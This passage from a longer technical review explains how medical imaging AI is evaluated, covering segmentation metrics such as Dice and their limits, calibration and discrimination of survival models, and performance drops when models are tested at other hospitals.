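Dice is also uninformative about patients who have no tumour. When the reference is empty, a single wrongly marked voxel makes Dice zero, and if the model marks nothing, the formula divides zero by zero. Many studies calculate Dice only on images with a lesion. In *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision*, Alsaid, Shrestha and Abbas (2026) trained two versions of a network that both had a mean Dice of 0.76 on 97 images with a lesion. On 20 images of healthy breasts, however, one version marked a lesion in 14 and the other in 5. They trained each version only once, so some of this difference may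 be due to chance.

### Experts disagree about the reference

All these scores treat the reference as correct, although two experts rarely draw the same contour. *Overview of the Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation* (Wahid, Dede and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement for a 2024 competition on head and neck tumours that used MRI instead of PET/CT. Three or four physicians independently contoured each of 202 patients from MD Anderson. Before treatment, the median Dice between two physicians was 0.75 for the primary tumour and 0.85 for the lymph nodes. A few weeks into radiotherapy, when some tumours had shrunk or disappeared, the median for the primary tumour was 0.56.

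The competition also allows a comparison with models. It used aggregated Dice, which adds up the voxels of all patients before dividing:

| | Best model | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Before radiotherapy | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| During radiotherapy | 0.733 | 0.714 |

Wahid and colleagues conclude that the best models surpassed the physicians' agreement with one another. But the organisers scored the models against a consensus of the physicians' contours, and the physicians against each other. A consensus smooths out individual habits, so it is easier to match than any one colleague's contour. A fairer test would compare each physician with a consensus of the others. There is also a bias in the physicians' favour, because their figures leave out patients on whom they disagreed so strongly that a senior colleague settled the contour. The results support the claim that, at the hospital that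 supplied the training data, the best models were about as close to the reference as physicians were to each other, but they do not establish that the models were better.

Once a model reaches that level, a higher Dice score may mean only that it has learned the habits of the people who drew the reference segmentation.

Some disagreement comes not from judgement but from contouring guidelines, which differ on where one organ ends and the next begins. *Cross-anatomical evaluation of a deep-learning auto-contouring system*, a test of a commercial product on 120 cases, found that the brainstem often needed small corrections at its top and bottom edges. It attributes most such inconsistencies to different definitions of the organ rather than to algorithm failures. These differences can affect treatment. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, a study of head and neck radiotherapy,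 the brainstem dose differed by 4.5 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) between manual and automatic contours, possibly because the clinicians and the software separated the brainstem from the spinal cord in different places. If a hospital's guideline differs from the one used for the reference contours, its staff may have to make the same correction for every patient, even when the published Dice score is high.

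Readers can agree better on a tumour's size than on its outline. *PET Tumour Segmentation in Head and Neck Cancer* compared volume measurements in 154 patients and found intraclass correlations of at least 0.90, both between two readers and when one reader repeated the measurements. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in volume that comes from real differences between patients. It tends to be high when tumours vary widely in size, so a high value does not rule out large percentage errors in small tumours.

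### What an average hides

Suppose model X has a Dice score of 0.86 on each of 100 patients, and model Y has 0.90 on 95 patients and 0.10 on the other five. Both have a mean of 0.86. Clinicians would make modest corrections to every contour from model X, while model Y would save them more work on most patients but fail on five.

Kataria and colleagues found a similar spread in real data. LesionTracer's median volume error was 18 percent, but the mean was 37 percent, and 39 percent of patients had an error above 25 percent. These figures may be optimistic, because an earlier stage of training had included the same scans with their labels, although each patient was tested on a version of the model that had not trained on them in the final stage.

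A good Dice for an individual patient did not guarantee an accurate volume either. Using illustrative thresholds of 0.80 for Dice and 25 percent for volume error, Kataria and colleagues found that the two measures disagreed for 82 of the 489 patients. Half of these patients had a good Dice and a bad volume. The other half had a poor Dice but an acceptable volume, often because missed tumour and wrongly marked tissue cancelled out. Yet ranking five models by mean Dice gave exactly the same order as ranking them by mean volume error. Mean Dice can thus be a reasonable guide for choosing a model, even though it is a poor guide to whether a single patient's volume is right, such as the 18.4 millilitres for the man with the tongue tumour.

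A more useful report would plot each patient's score as a separate dot, as Reinke and colleagues recommend, because even a box plot can hide a cluster of failures. It would also give the share of patients below a failure threshold set in advance, and the share of lesions missed in each size group. If some patients contributed many images, the testers should average each patient's scores first, so that one patient with many easy images can't inflate the overall result.

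The report also needs confidence intervals, because failures are rare and test sets are small. If a model fails on none of 50 patients, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Papers rarely include such intervals. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, where 94.8 percent of segmentation papers reported Dice. It found that more than half of the papers it covered gave no estimate of uncertainty, and that only five segmentation papers gave a standard deviation on an independent test set.

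### Choosing metrics to fit the problem

Researchers often pick a metric because earlier papers used it. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Methods* in 2024) proposes starting from the clinical problem instead. A group of 73 experts developed the framework through workshops and repeated surveys, and kept recommendations that more than 75 percent of them agreed on.

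The user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties that affect the choice of metrics, such as whether the boundary, volume or centre of a structure matters most, how small the structures are, how reliable the reference is, and whether some images contain no target. A decision tree then maps the answers to a set of metrics. The group generally recommends combining an overlap score with a boundary score, adding detection scores when separate objects matter, and reporting confidence intervals for all results. If the reference contours are imprecise, the default boundary score is surface Dice. If lesions vary greatly in size, the group recommends reporting results separately by size.

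For the hospital's model, suitable measures would probably be recall and precision for lesions, Dice and surface Dice for each lesion found, and the error in total volume, because the survival model uses that volume.

The framework is based on agreement among experts. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test their advice against a ground truth, because none exists for the best metric. They also left out how to handle reference annotations from several experts who disagree, which is a large gap for tumours.

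Some later work follows the advice. *Robust Renal Mass Segmentation on CT* (2025) cites the framework as its reason for adding HD95 to Dice, and it counts missed and falsely detected kidney tumours separately. *GLOW-FDG* (2026) reports precision, recall and F1 by lesion, as well as Dice, for a whole-body PET/CT model whose validation data include 63 head and neck patients. However, the HECKTOR competition scores its 2026 segmentation task by mean Dice per patient, according to *HERMES*, which describes one of the entries. Under this scoring, missing a small node next to a large one barely lowers a team's score.

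Urooj and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that the framework has failed to influence the field. They audited 27 papers on polyp segmentation from 2015 to 2026 and found that 25 did not report HD95, 25 did not report recall and 26 had no test of statistical significance. Their table suggests slightly more progress, since the two papers with HD95 and the one with a significance test were all published after the framework. However, none of those three reported recall, even though a missed polyp is the most serious error in screening.

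The omissions can change which model looks best. When Urooj and colleagues retested five polyp models on three datasets that the models had not trained on, Polyp-PVT had the highest Dice on all three. PVT-CASCADE had the highest F1 for detecting polyps because it raised fewer false alarms.

### Editing time, dose and clinicians' ratings

Even well-chosen geometric scores are indirect measures of what a radiotherapy department wants to know, such as how long the contours take to correct and whether the errors change the dose to healthy organs.

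*Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model* (Delopoulos, Marschner and colleagues, 2025) reports how long two physicians took to contour nine organs when planning treatment for lung cancer patients. They corrected a model's contours in 11 cases and drew the contours by hand in another 11. The median total time was about 25 minutes by hand and 12.5 minutes with the model, not counting roughly three minutes for running the model and importing its output.

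Nearly all of the time saved was on the lungs. The model's contours of the oesophagus had a median Dice of 0.85 against the corrected versions, yet correcting them took slightly longer than drawing them from scratch (161 seconds compared with 146). Dice, HD95 and surface Dice all had weak or negligible correlations with correction time, except for the aorta, oesophagus and left lung. With 11 patients and dozens of correlations, the study could easily have missed real relationships or found spurious ones. Rusanov and colleagues cite other studies in which editing time correlated more strongly with surface Dice than with Dice, and also more strongly with added path length, which measures how much of the contour a clinician has to redraw.

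The effect of a contour error on radiation dose depends on where the error is. Ni, Chuk and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically focused training and evaluation of organs-at-risk segmentation via deep learning*, studied brachytherapy for cervical cancer, in which doctors place a radiation source inside the body. The dose limit for each nearby organ applies to its most irradiated two cubic centimetres, so an error on the far side of the bladder hardly affects the dose figure, but the same error next to the source may change it a great deal. Ni and colleagues kept each treatment plan fixed, replaced the clinical contours with the model's, and calculated how much the dose figure changed. The correlation with this change was −0.15 for Dice, 0.22 for HD95 and −0.20 for surface Dice. A version of Dice that gives more weight to errors near the target reached −0.54, a clear improvement, but it still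 explains only about 30 percent of the variation, and the team tested its own metric on patients from its own hospital.

Ordinary Dice did better in *Implementation of intelligent All-in-one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy*, where it correlated at 0.63 with changes in how closely the dose fitted the target. A likely reason is that the contours in this study outlined the target itself. The beam has to follow the target's whole border, so an error on any side affects the fit. Dice may therefore be more informative about dose for tumours than for the organs around them.

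Acceptability ratings record whether clinicians would use a contour. In the cervical cancer study, one physician accepted more than 94 percent of the bladder and rectum contours but only about half of the sigmoid colon and small bowel contours. The small bowel also had the lowest weighted Dice, so scores and ratings roughly agreed on which organs were difficult.

Ratings are hard to compare between studies. Rusanov and colleagues report that scales range from 2 to 11 points, and that some measure acceptability while others measure satisfaction or expected usefulness. The four-point scale in *Evaluation of AI-based auto-contouring tools in radiotherapy* at least bases each grade on how much work the contour still needs, from 0 (faster to erase and start again) to 3 (ready to use).

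Some studies call a contour clinically acceptable without asking a clinician. *Deep Learning-Based CT Segmentation of a Non-radiopaque Hydrogel Rectal Spacer* defined the term as a Dice of at least 0.75 and a mean distance between surfaces of at most 2 millimetres. The spacer, a gel that separates the rectum from the prostate, does not show on CT, so nobody could judge the contour by eye. But under this definition, the label adds no evidence beyond the two scores. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy*, a review, warns against inferring acceptability from Dice alone. It recommends reporting how many contours experienced clinicians would accept with little or no editing, what rating scale was used and, where possible, how well the clinicians agreed.

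## Measuring the accuracy of a survival prediction

The accuracy of survival estimates can be judged only across many patients, and it has two parts. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is how closely its predicted risks match how often events occur. Studies nearly always measure discrimination, but a patient given a 71 percent chance of survival is relying on the model's calibration.

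### The Cox model and its deep-learning successors

Many survival models in medicine build on one that the statistician David Cox published in 1972. It describes the hazard, which is the rate at which an event occurs at time $t$ among patients who have not yet had it:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

Here $x$ stands for the patient's data, such as age or tumour volume, and $\beta$ for the weight the model gives them. With several inputs, $\beta x$ is the sum of each input times its weight. The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ belongs to a patient with $\beta x = 0$. The survival curve follows from the hazard:

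$$S(t \mid x) = S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta x)}$$

If baseline two-year survival is 80 percent and the man with the tongue tumour has 1.53 times the baseline hazard, his estimated two-year survival is $0.80^{1.53}$, or 71 percent. The model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that this factor stays the same throughout follow-up.

To find the weights, the fitting procedure goes through the deaths in the training data one at a time. For each, it compares the patient who died, $i$, with everyone the hospital was still following at that moment, and calculates the chance that the death would be this patient's:

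$$\frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j}}$$

It then chooses the weights that maximize the product of these fractions, called the partial likelihood. Censored patients count in the denominators until they leave. The baseline hazard cancels out of every fraction, so the procedure estimates patients' relative risk but not their absolute risk. The developer has to estimate $S_0(t)$ separately. A hospital that downloads a model without $S_0(t)$ can rank its patients by risk but cannot calculate the 71 percent.

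Deep-learning models depart from this design to different degrees. DeepSurv replaces $\beta x$ with the output of a neural network, so the effect of one input can depend on another, but it keeps proportional hazards. DeepHit divides time into intervals and estimates the probability of the event in each one. Two patients' survival curves can then cross, as they might if one treatment has an early risk and a later advantage. Other networks take the image itself as an input and learn which features to extract.

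The extra flexibility of a deep learning model does not always help much. *Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting Overall Survival* compared DeepSurv with a Cox model on 472 patients who received palliative radiotherapy for bone metastases. DeepSurv scored 0.779 and the Cox model 0.763 on the concordance index, the usual measure of discrimination. The study describes these scores as comparable.

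### Ranking patients with the concordance index

The concordance index, or C-index, is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who had the event first. Tied predictions count as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

A pair is comparable only if the data show who had the event first. The patient who died at 14 months and the one who was alive after three years form a comparable pair. Neither can form a pair with the woman who moved abroad after nine months, because nobody knows whether she died before or after them. Harrell's version of the index leaves such pairs out, which makes the result depend on how many patients the hospital lost track of and when. Uno's version gives more weight to the remaining pairs to correct for this.

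PET/CT models of head and neck cancer typically have a moderate C-index. *Radiomics Using Fused PET and CT Data for Prognostic and Diagnostic Modeling* (Al Mopti, Alqahtani and Alshehri, 2026) pooled results from nine independent groups of patients and obtained a C-index of 0.711. Its expected range for a new group of patients is 0.559, barely better than chance, to 0.862.

The index depends only on the order of the predictions. If a developer halved every predicted risk, it would not change at all.

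### A perfect ranking with the wrong percentages

Suppose a hospital tests a model on four groups of 100 patients, and doctors offer more intensive treatment to anyone whose two-year risk of death is above 35 percent.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk of death | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Model's prediction | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Deaths among 100 patients | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
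| Model selects for treatment | No | No | No | Yes |
| True risk is above 35% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model ranks the groups perfectly, but it predicts 100 deaths when 200 patients die, and it selects only one of the three groups that qualify for treatment. The error matters most close to the treatment threshold. The predictions for groups 1 and 2 are both wrong by half, but this changes the decision only for group 2, where 100 patients miss treatment they qualify for.

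A related measure, the area under the curve (AUC) at two years, is the chance that a random patient who died by then had a higher predicted risk than a random survivor. The model ranks the four groups perfectly, but its AUC is only 0.75 because deaths within each group are random. A model with exactly correct risks for the four groups would also score 0.75, so the AUC cannot distinguish the two models.

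To check calibration at a fixed time, such as two years, testers group patients by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with its observed event rate. They estimate the observed rate with the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each censored patient's data up to the date of last contact. On a plot of observed rates against predictions, a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. Two numbers summarise the result. Calibration-in-the-large compares the overall observed and predicted rates, for example 50 percent observed and 25 percent predicted. The calibration slope measures whether predictions are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low, which is common when a model has fitted chance patterns in a small dataset.

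Real models can also do well on one property and badly on the other. *Predicting the prognosis of epithelial ovarian cancer patients* compared DeepSurv, DeepHit and a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees. On patients outside the development group, the forest had the lowest C-index (0.634, compared with 0.672 for DeepSurv) but the best calibration. DeepSurv was the study's overall choice, though a hospital that wanted percentages to discuss with patients could reasonably have chosen the forest.

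### The Brier score and net benefit

The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, where an event counts as 1 and no event as 0. For survival data, testers have to allow for patients whose outcome at time $t$ is unknown:

$$\text{BS}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - r_i)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted risk by time $t$, $y_i$ is the outcome and $w_i$ is a weight. Patients lost to follow-up before $t$ get a weight of zero. The others get a weight of one divided by the estimated probability of still being under observation at the time of their event, or at $t$ if they had no event by then. If that probability is 75 percent, a patient counts as 1.33 patients, to make up for similar patients who were lost to follow-up.

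Lower scores are better. With no censoring, the model in the example scores 0.275, and one with correct risks would score 0.20. Giving every patient the average risk of 50 percent would score 0.25, which is better than the model's score.

A Brier score depends on how common the event is, so it should be compared with the score of a model that ignores individual differences. *Machine learning identifies prognosticators of intracranial metastatic disease* reports a score of 0.009, averaged over five years, for predicting the spread of breast cancer to the brain, where 0 would be perfect. Few of these patients developed brain metastases, so a model that ignored individual differences would have scored about 0.014. The improvement is 35 percent, which is substantial but less striking than the raw score.

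Neither score depends on what doctors do with a prediction. Net benefit does:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The threshold $p$ is the risk at which doctors would act. True positives ($TP$) are patients above the threshold who have the event, and false positives ($FP$) are patients above it who do not. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ sets how much each false positive counts against a true positive. Doctors who act at 35 percent accept up to 65 unnecessary treatments to reach 35 patients who need them, so each false positive offsets 35/65, or 0.54, of a true positive.

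| Strategy at a 35% threshold | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the model as supplied | 80 | 20 | 0.17 |
| Treat everybody | 200 | 200 | 0.23 |
| Use correct risks | 180 | 120 | 0.29 |

The hospital would do better to treat every patient than to follow this model, even though the model ranks the groups perfectly. If the model predicted the risks correctly, its net benefit would be 0.12 higher, which is equivalent to finding 12 more true positives per 100 patients with no extra unnecessary treatment.

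A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients differ on when treatment is worthwhile. The net benefit formula assumes that treatment helps those who receive it. It also becomes harder to apply once doctors act on the predictions, because treatment can change the outcomes.

*Preoperative CT deep learning of tumor and visceral adipose tissue* reports all of these measures for a model that predicts colorectal cancer recurrence. It evaluates discrimination, calibration, prediction error and net benefit at 12, 24 and 36 months, using methods that allow for censoring.

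### When another event comes first

Death without a relapse is a competing risk, an event that prevents the one a study is measuring. A study that censors patients at such a death, as HECKTOR does, overestimates how many patients will relapse.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients die of other causes early on and 30 of the remaining 80 later relapse. The share who relapse is 30 percent, but the Kaplan–Meier method, with the deaths censored, would give 37.5 percent. A patient who wants to know his chance of relapse needs the cumulative incidence, which counts those who died first as not having relapsed.

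The brain metastasis study fitted one Cox model for metastasis and another for death without metastasis, then combined the two hazards into a cumulative incidence for each patient. The hospital's two-year survival model does not need to account for competing risks because it counts death from any cause, but a model trained on HECKTOR's recurrence outcome does, because a patient can die before the cancer recurs.

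### From a contour error to a survival estimate

All these measures apply to the model's final output, but some of the error in that output may come from the scan software. The effect of a wrong tumour volume is easy to calculate for a Cox model. The numbers here are illustrative and not from a fitted model.

Suppose the hazard rises 1.3-fold with each doubling of tumour volume and a patient's true chance of surviving two years is 70 percent. If the contour contains only half the true volume, the model divides his hazard by 1.3 and estimates his chance of survival at $0.70^{1/1.3}$, or about 76 percent. If the contour contains twice the true volume, the estimate is $0.70^{1.3}$, or about 63 percent.

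Smaller errors have little effect under these assumptions. LesionTracer, the whole-body PET/CT model from the previous section, had a median volume error of 18 percent, which would move the estimate by about two percentage points. But an error that halved the volume would lower the patient's predicted risk of death from 30 to 24 percent, so doctors who intensify treatment when the risk is above 25 percent would no longer offer him more intensive treatment.

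Many published models use much more than volume. In radiomics, software calculates hundreds of measurements of shape, brightness and texture inside the contour, and a shift in the border can change many of them at once. In *Prediction of recurrence free survival of head and neck cancer using PET/CT*, Furukawa, McGowan and Papież (2024) tested this on HECKTOR data from 488 patients by shrinking or enlarging the expert contours, extracting the measurements again and fitting new Cox models that also used clinical data.

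| Contour | C-index on test patients |
|---|---|
| Expert contour | 0.74 |
| Shrunk by one 2 mm voxel | 0.69 |
| Enlarged by one voxel | 0.64 |
| Enlarged by two voxels | 0.67 |
| No image data, clinical data only | 0.67 |

With enlarged contours, the image measurements no longer added anything to the clinical data. But the test set had only about 37 patients, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and it would be odd for a two-voxel error to do less harm than a one-voxel error. Shrinking the contour barely changed the CT-based model's score (0.73 and 0.74) but lowered the PET-based model's score from 0.65 to 0.61, possibly because the blurred rim of a tumour on PET contains useful information.

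Furukawa and colleagues also refitted the model for each set of contours, which can hide an error. If every contour in the training data had half the true volume, a Cox model that uses the logarithm of volume would absorb the difference into its baseline and give the same survival estimates as it would with the correct volumes. If a hospital buys a finished model, the same error in its own contours would change the estimates, because the model's weights and baseline were fitted to contours from elsewhere.

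Studies of brain tumours give mixed results on whether automatic contours can replace manual ones in survival prediction. In *Comparative analysis of deep learning and radiomic signatures for overall survival prediction*, models that used manual contours had a mean AUC of 0.66 on test patients, while those that used automatic contours had a mean of 0.47, no better than guessing. Restricting the models to robust measurements raised these figures to 0.70 and 0.55. *Radiomics Outperforms Conventional Tumor Volume in Prognostic Stratification Across Independent Glioma Cohorts* found a correlation of 0.84 between risk scores from automatic and manual contours. With manual contours, however, the score's association with survival was no longer statistically significant (hazard ratio 1.32, 95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 2.09). That interval includes the estimate of about 1.65 from automatic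 contours, so the two hazard ratios may not differ.

Choosing stable measurements seems to make survival models less sensitive to differences between clinicians' contours. According to *Segmentation variability and radiomics stability for predicting triple-negative breast cancer subtype*, Kothari and colleagues found that models using only robust features kept their prognostic ability across different clinicians' contours.

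These results concern ranking or association with survival, so a hospital can't use them to tell how many percentage points a patient's survival estimate would change if the automatic contours were corrected. It could find out by running its survival model twice on the same patients, once with the automatic contours and once with a radiation oncologist's corrections.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

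Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks to fit outcomes in a new group of patients without retraining the whole model. The simplest version changes only the baseline. In the four-group example, multiplying every patient's hazard by about 2.6 makes the predicted total match the 200 deaths. The predictions of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent become roughly 24, 44, 60 and 73 percent. Doctors would now select the right three groups, although the risks are still slightly too close together. Adjusting the calibration slope as well would spread them out.

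Recalibration also works for a contour error that is the same for everyone. If the contouring model always halves the tumour volume, it divides every patient's hazard by 1.3, and multiplying the baseline hazard by 1.3 cancels the error exactly. Recalibration doesn't work if the model halves the volume of some tumours and doubles that of others. Those errors change the order of patients by predicted risk. Neither adjustment can restore the correct order or change the C-index, because both keep patients in their existing order as long as the slope is positive.

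Recalibration cannot add information that the model lacks. *Prognostic modeling in head and neck cancer* (Gouthamchand, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) reports that five-year survival ranges from almost 90 percent for throat cancers caused by human papillomavirus (HPV) to 25 percent for advanced cancers of the lower throat. Suppose a model without HPV status predicts a 30 percent risk of death for two equally large groups, one HPV-positive with a true risk of 15 percent and one HPV-negative with a true risk of 45 percent. The average prediction is already correct, so recalibration changes nothing, and every prediction remains wrong by 15 percentage points.

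Recalibration needs local patients with known outcomes, and for two-year survival that means records at least two years old. If too few of those patients died, recalibration may replace one error with another. Testers should report performance before recalibration as well as after. The colorectal cancer study fixed its models before testing them on external patients and did not recalibrate them, so its results show how the models would have performed in a hospital that used them as supplied.

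### How often studies check calibration

In *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, Jennings, Broad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 48 studies of models that predict cancer survival from microscope slides combined with genetic and other molecular data. All 48 measured discrimination, but only four assessed calibration. In radiology, *Accuracy of Radiomics-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Risk of Recurrence* found that five of 30 lung cancer studies reported calibration statistics. Seven reported decision curves, so at least two presented a net benefit without calibration statistics. Al Mopti and colleagues examined 100 studies of combined PET/CT models in head and neck cancer, 88 of them prognostic, and concluded that calibration "is almost never given".

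The record is better among cancer prediction models in general when researchers test them on data not used to develop them. *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement* (Whittle, Legha and colleagues, 2026) examined 89 such studies from June and July 2023. Calibration was assessed in 57 of them and clinical utility in 33. Only 22 explained how they had calculated the predictions, and without that explanation a reader may be unable to tell which baseline was used to calculate the percentages.

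A study can include an external test and still lack other important checks. Gouthamchand and colleagues reviewed only head and neck imaging studies with an external test, and none of the 23 had assessed clinical utility, for example with a decision curve. The studies with the highest reported discrimination also had some of the weakest methods.

The same review offers some support for the hospital's plan to use volume instead of hundreds of image measurements. In one study, tumour volume alone predicted survival better than CT radiomics. In the largest study, whose models were trained on patients from one institution in Toronto, the best model combined medical records with tumour volume. In other studies, image measurements did improve predictions. Al Mopti and colleagues estimate that combined PET/CT models raise the C-index by an average of 0.091 over clinical data alone, but for a new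 group of patients the expected change ranges from a loss of 0.077 to a gain of 0.260.

### Judging the studies with PROBAST+AI

*PROBAST+AI* is a tool for judging studies of prediction models, whether they use regression or AI. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) developed it through three rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting to replace the 2019 version. A companion guideline, TRIPOD+AI, covers what a paper should report.

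The tool assesses separately how well developers built a model and how far readers can trust its test results. Sixteen questions cover development quality, and 18 cover the risk of bias in evaluation, meaning the risk that the reported accuracy is systematically too high or too low. A rigorous test can give reliable results even when the model is badly built and performs poorly, but a careless test can make even a well-built model look better or worse than it is.

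Both sets of questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Under analysis, assessors ask whether the study handled censored patients appropriately and whether it evaluated calibration, discrimination and net benefit. They also ask about class imbalance. When few patients die, some developers duplicate the records of those who died in the training data to help the model learn from them. This makes death look more common than it is and inflates the predicted risks, so they need to recalibrate the model afterwards.

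Assessors answer each question on a scale from yes to no and then rate the risk in each domain as low, high or unclear. A single "no" does not automatically make a domain high-risk, but one high-risk domain normally makes the overall rating high.

Few studies of imaging or cancer survival models do well:

- Al Mopti and colleagues rated all 100 PET/CT studies at high risk of bias, in every case because of the analysis. Common reasons were that studies had not assessed calibration, had not corrected for choosing the best of many candidate models, or had not given the number of events.
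- Jennings and colleagues rated the analysis at high risk in 45 of their 48 studies and found no study at low risk overall. None justified its sample size, and 26 did not give the number of events.
- *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* covered 28 studies and rated the evaluation at high risk in 13, unclear in 13 and low in two.

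Some of the difference between these reviews may come from the assessors. Moons and colleagues provide an "unclear" rating for studies that report too little to judge. Al Mopti and colleagues gave a low rating only if a paper supplied the necessary evidence, and their reasons for a high rating included missing calibration and missing event counts. A high rating means that a model's published accuracy is a poor guide to its real accuracy, not that its predictions are wrong. When all 100 studies receive the same rating, a hospital cannot use the ratings to choose between them.

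## Testing a model on patients from other hospitals

A model that does well on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data may do worse on patients from other hospitals. The usual reason is domain shift, a difference between that training data and the data the model receives in use. A new hospital may have a different scanner, sicker patients or its own way of drawing contours.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external accuracy for 86 deep-learning algorithms that diagnose disease from scans. Seventy of them were less accurate on external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, 42 lost at least 0.05, and 21 of those lost at least 0.10. A broader review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could make the same comparison for 77 studies and found an average fall of 6 percent, with results ranging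 from a 4 percent improvement to a 44 percent fall.

Some of this loss comes from how developers choose a model, not from differences between hospitals. Developers often train many versions and keep the one with the best internal score. That score is partly luck, which does not carry over to new patients. But developers whose models fail at other hospitals have little reason to publish the result, so real losses may be larger than published ones. Yu and colleagues list this publication bias among the limits of their review.

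### Ways to set up the test

In leave-one-hospital-out testing, developers train a model on every hospital except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. This gives a separate score for each hospital without new data. It works poorly when one hospital supplies much of the data. In the 2026 HECKTOR training data, Wang and colleagues count 444 patients from MD Anderson and only 11 from the smallest contributor. Leaving out MD Anderson removes 57 percent of the training data, so a low score might only mean that the model had too few examples. Leaving out the smallest hospital gives a score based on only 11 patients. Each round also trains a new model, so the results describe the training method and not the finished model a hospital would install.

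Testing a model on a group of patients left out of its training can reveal a large drop in accuracy. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review, lists a study of movement and handwriting in Czech, Hungarian, American and Colombian patients. Balanced accuracy was about 82 percent in internal testing, but fell to between 38 and 65 percent when the researchers left out one language group at a time.

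A later-period test uses newer patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. It can detect the effects of a new scanner or treatment, but not most differences between hospitals. *Application of symmetry evaluation to deep learning algorithm in detection of mastoiditis* tested a model for X-rays of the bone behind the ear, both on later patients and on patients from another hospital. The AUC was 0.861 on the later patients and 0.845 on those from the other hospital, a difference well within the margin of error.

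A fully external test runs the finished model at a new hospital, but comparing the result with the internal score may be unfair. For *CRUX* (2026), a lung cancer survival model, the internal score is the mean score of five separately trained versions. The external score comes from averaging the five versions' predictions for each patient, which usually improves accuracy and can hide part of any loss at the new hospital. According to the paper, the two hospitals also differ in disease severity and event rate, so the gap between the scores does not measure how well the model transfers.

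### Two external tests with different results

*Touchstone Benchmark* reports a very large external test of segmentation, organised by Bassi, Li and colleagues. Fourteen teams trained 19 models on the same 5,195 CT scans, which came from 76 hospitals and had contours of nine abdominal structures. The organisers then ran the models on 5,160 scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which had supplied no training scans, and on 743 scans from the University Hospital Basel network.

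| Model | Mean Dice, Johns Hopkins | Mean Dice, Basel |
|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| U-Net | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Swin UNETR | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| UNETR | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| SAM-Adapter | 0.73 | 0.29 |

UNETR performed slightly worse than MedNeXt at Johns Hopkins, but in Basel the gap between them was 0.34. For the right kidney, SAM-Adapter's Dice score was 0.90 at Johns Hopkins and 0.09 in Basel.

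The models did worse in Basel than at Johns Hopkins, even though their training data included other scans from the Basel network. So whether a hospital is new to a model is a poor guide to how difficult its scans will be. One possible reason for the gap is that all the Johns Hopkins patients had received a contrast agent, which makes organs stand out, while some of the Basel patients had not. Touchstone does not include an internal score for comparison, so it measures how much accuracy varies between sites, but not how much it falls outside the training hospitals.

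When accuracy differs between hospitals, the next step is to find out why. The main causes affect contours and survival estimates differently:

| Cause | Effect on a contour | Effect on a survival estimate | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and protocol | Missed or fragmented lesions, shifted borders | Wrong tumour volume or image features | Compare scores by scanner and settings |
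| Case mix | Errors on unfamiliar anatomy or disease | Percentages too high or too low; sometimes worse ranking | Compare patient characteristics; plot calibration |
| Contouring conventions | Low score for a contour that follows the training guideline | Volume that does not mean what the model expects | Redraw a sample under the training guideline |
| Shortcuts | Usually small | Patients ranked by hospital instead of by disease | Score each hospital separately |
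| Leakage | Test score too high | Test score too high | Look for shared patients; check when staff recorded each input |

### Scanners and scanning protocols

Xie, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested 20 models that outline the lower jaw on 1,000 CT and cone-beam CT scans. According to a summary in *Clinical Evidence*, on the website of the software company Relu, the same model's Dice score could vary by up to 25 percent between favourable and adverse conditions. Sharp images, small cubic voxels and a neutral head position helped. Metal plates, screws and complex anatomy made the contours worse. A hospital can change some of these conditions, such as voxel size and head position, before it rejects a model.

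The results are more credible because the team chose the factors in advance. Its trial registration, in MedPath's *AI mandible benchmarking*, lists these factors, the accuracy measures and the reference, which is contours by two experts.

Schanne and colleagues tested their head and neck PET/CT model on deliberately degraded images. They applied six kinds of disturbance at three strengths to the CT and the PET separately, producing 36 altered versions of each patient's scan. Blur, motion and ghosting (faint copies of the image) lowered the median Dice by less than 0.05. Spike noise, which lays stripes across the image, and bias fields, which make some regions too bright, did much more damage and sometimes erased the nodal contour completely. Severe motion on PET could also create bright spots that looked like cancerous lymph nodes.

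Two radiation oncologists then rated contours on a five-point scale, and the team counted a rating of 3 or more as usable.

| Contours rated usable | Undisturbed scans (32) | Severely disturbed scans (18) |
|---|---|---|
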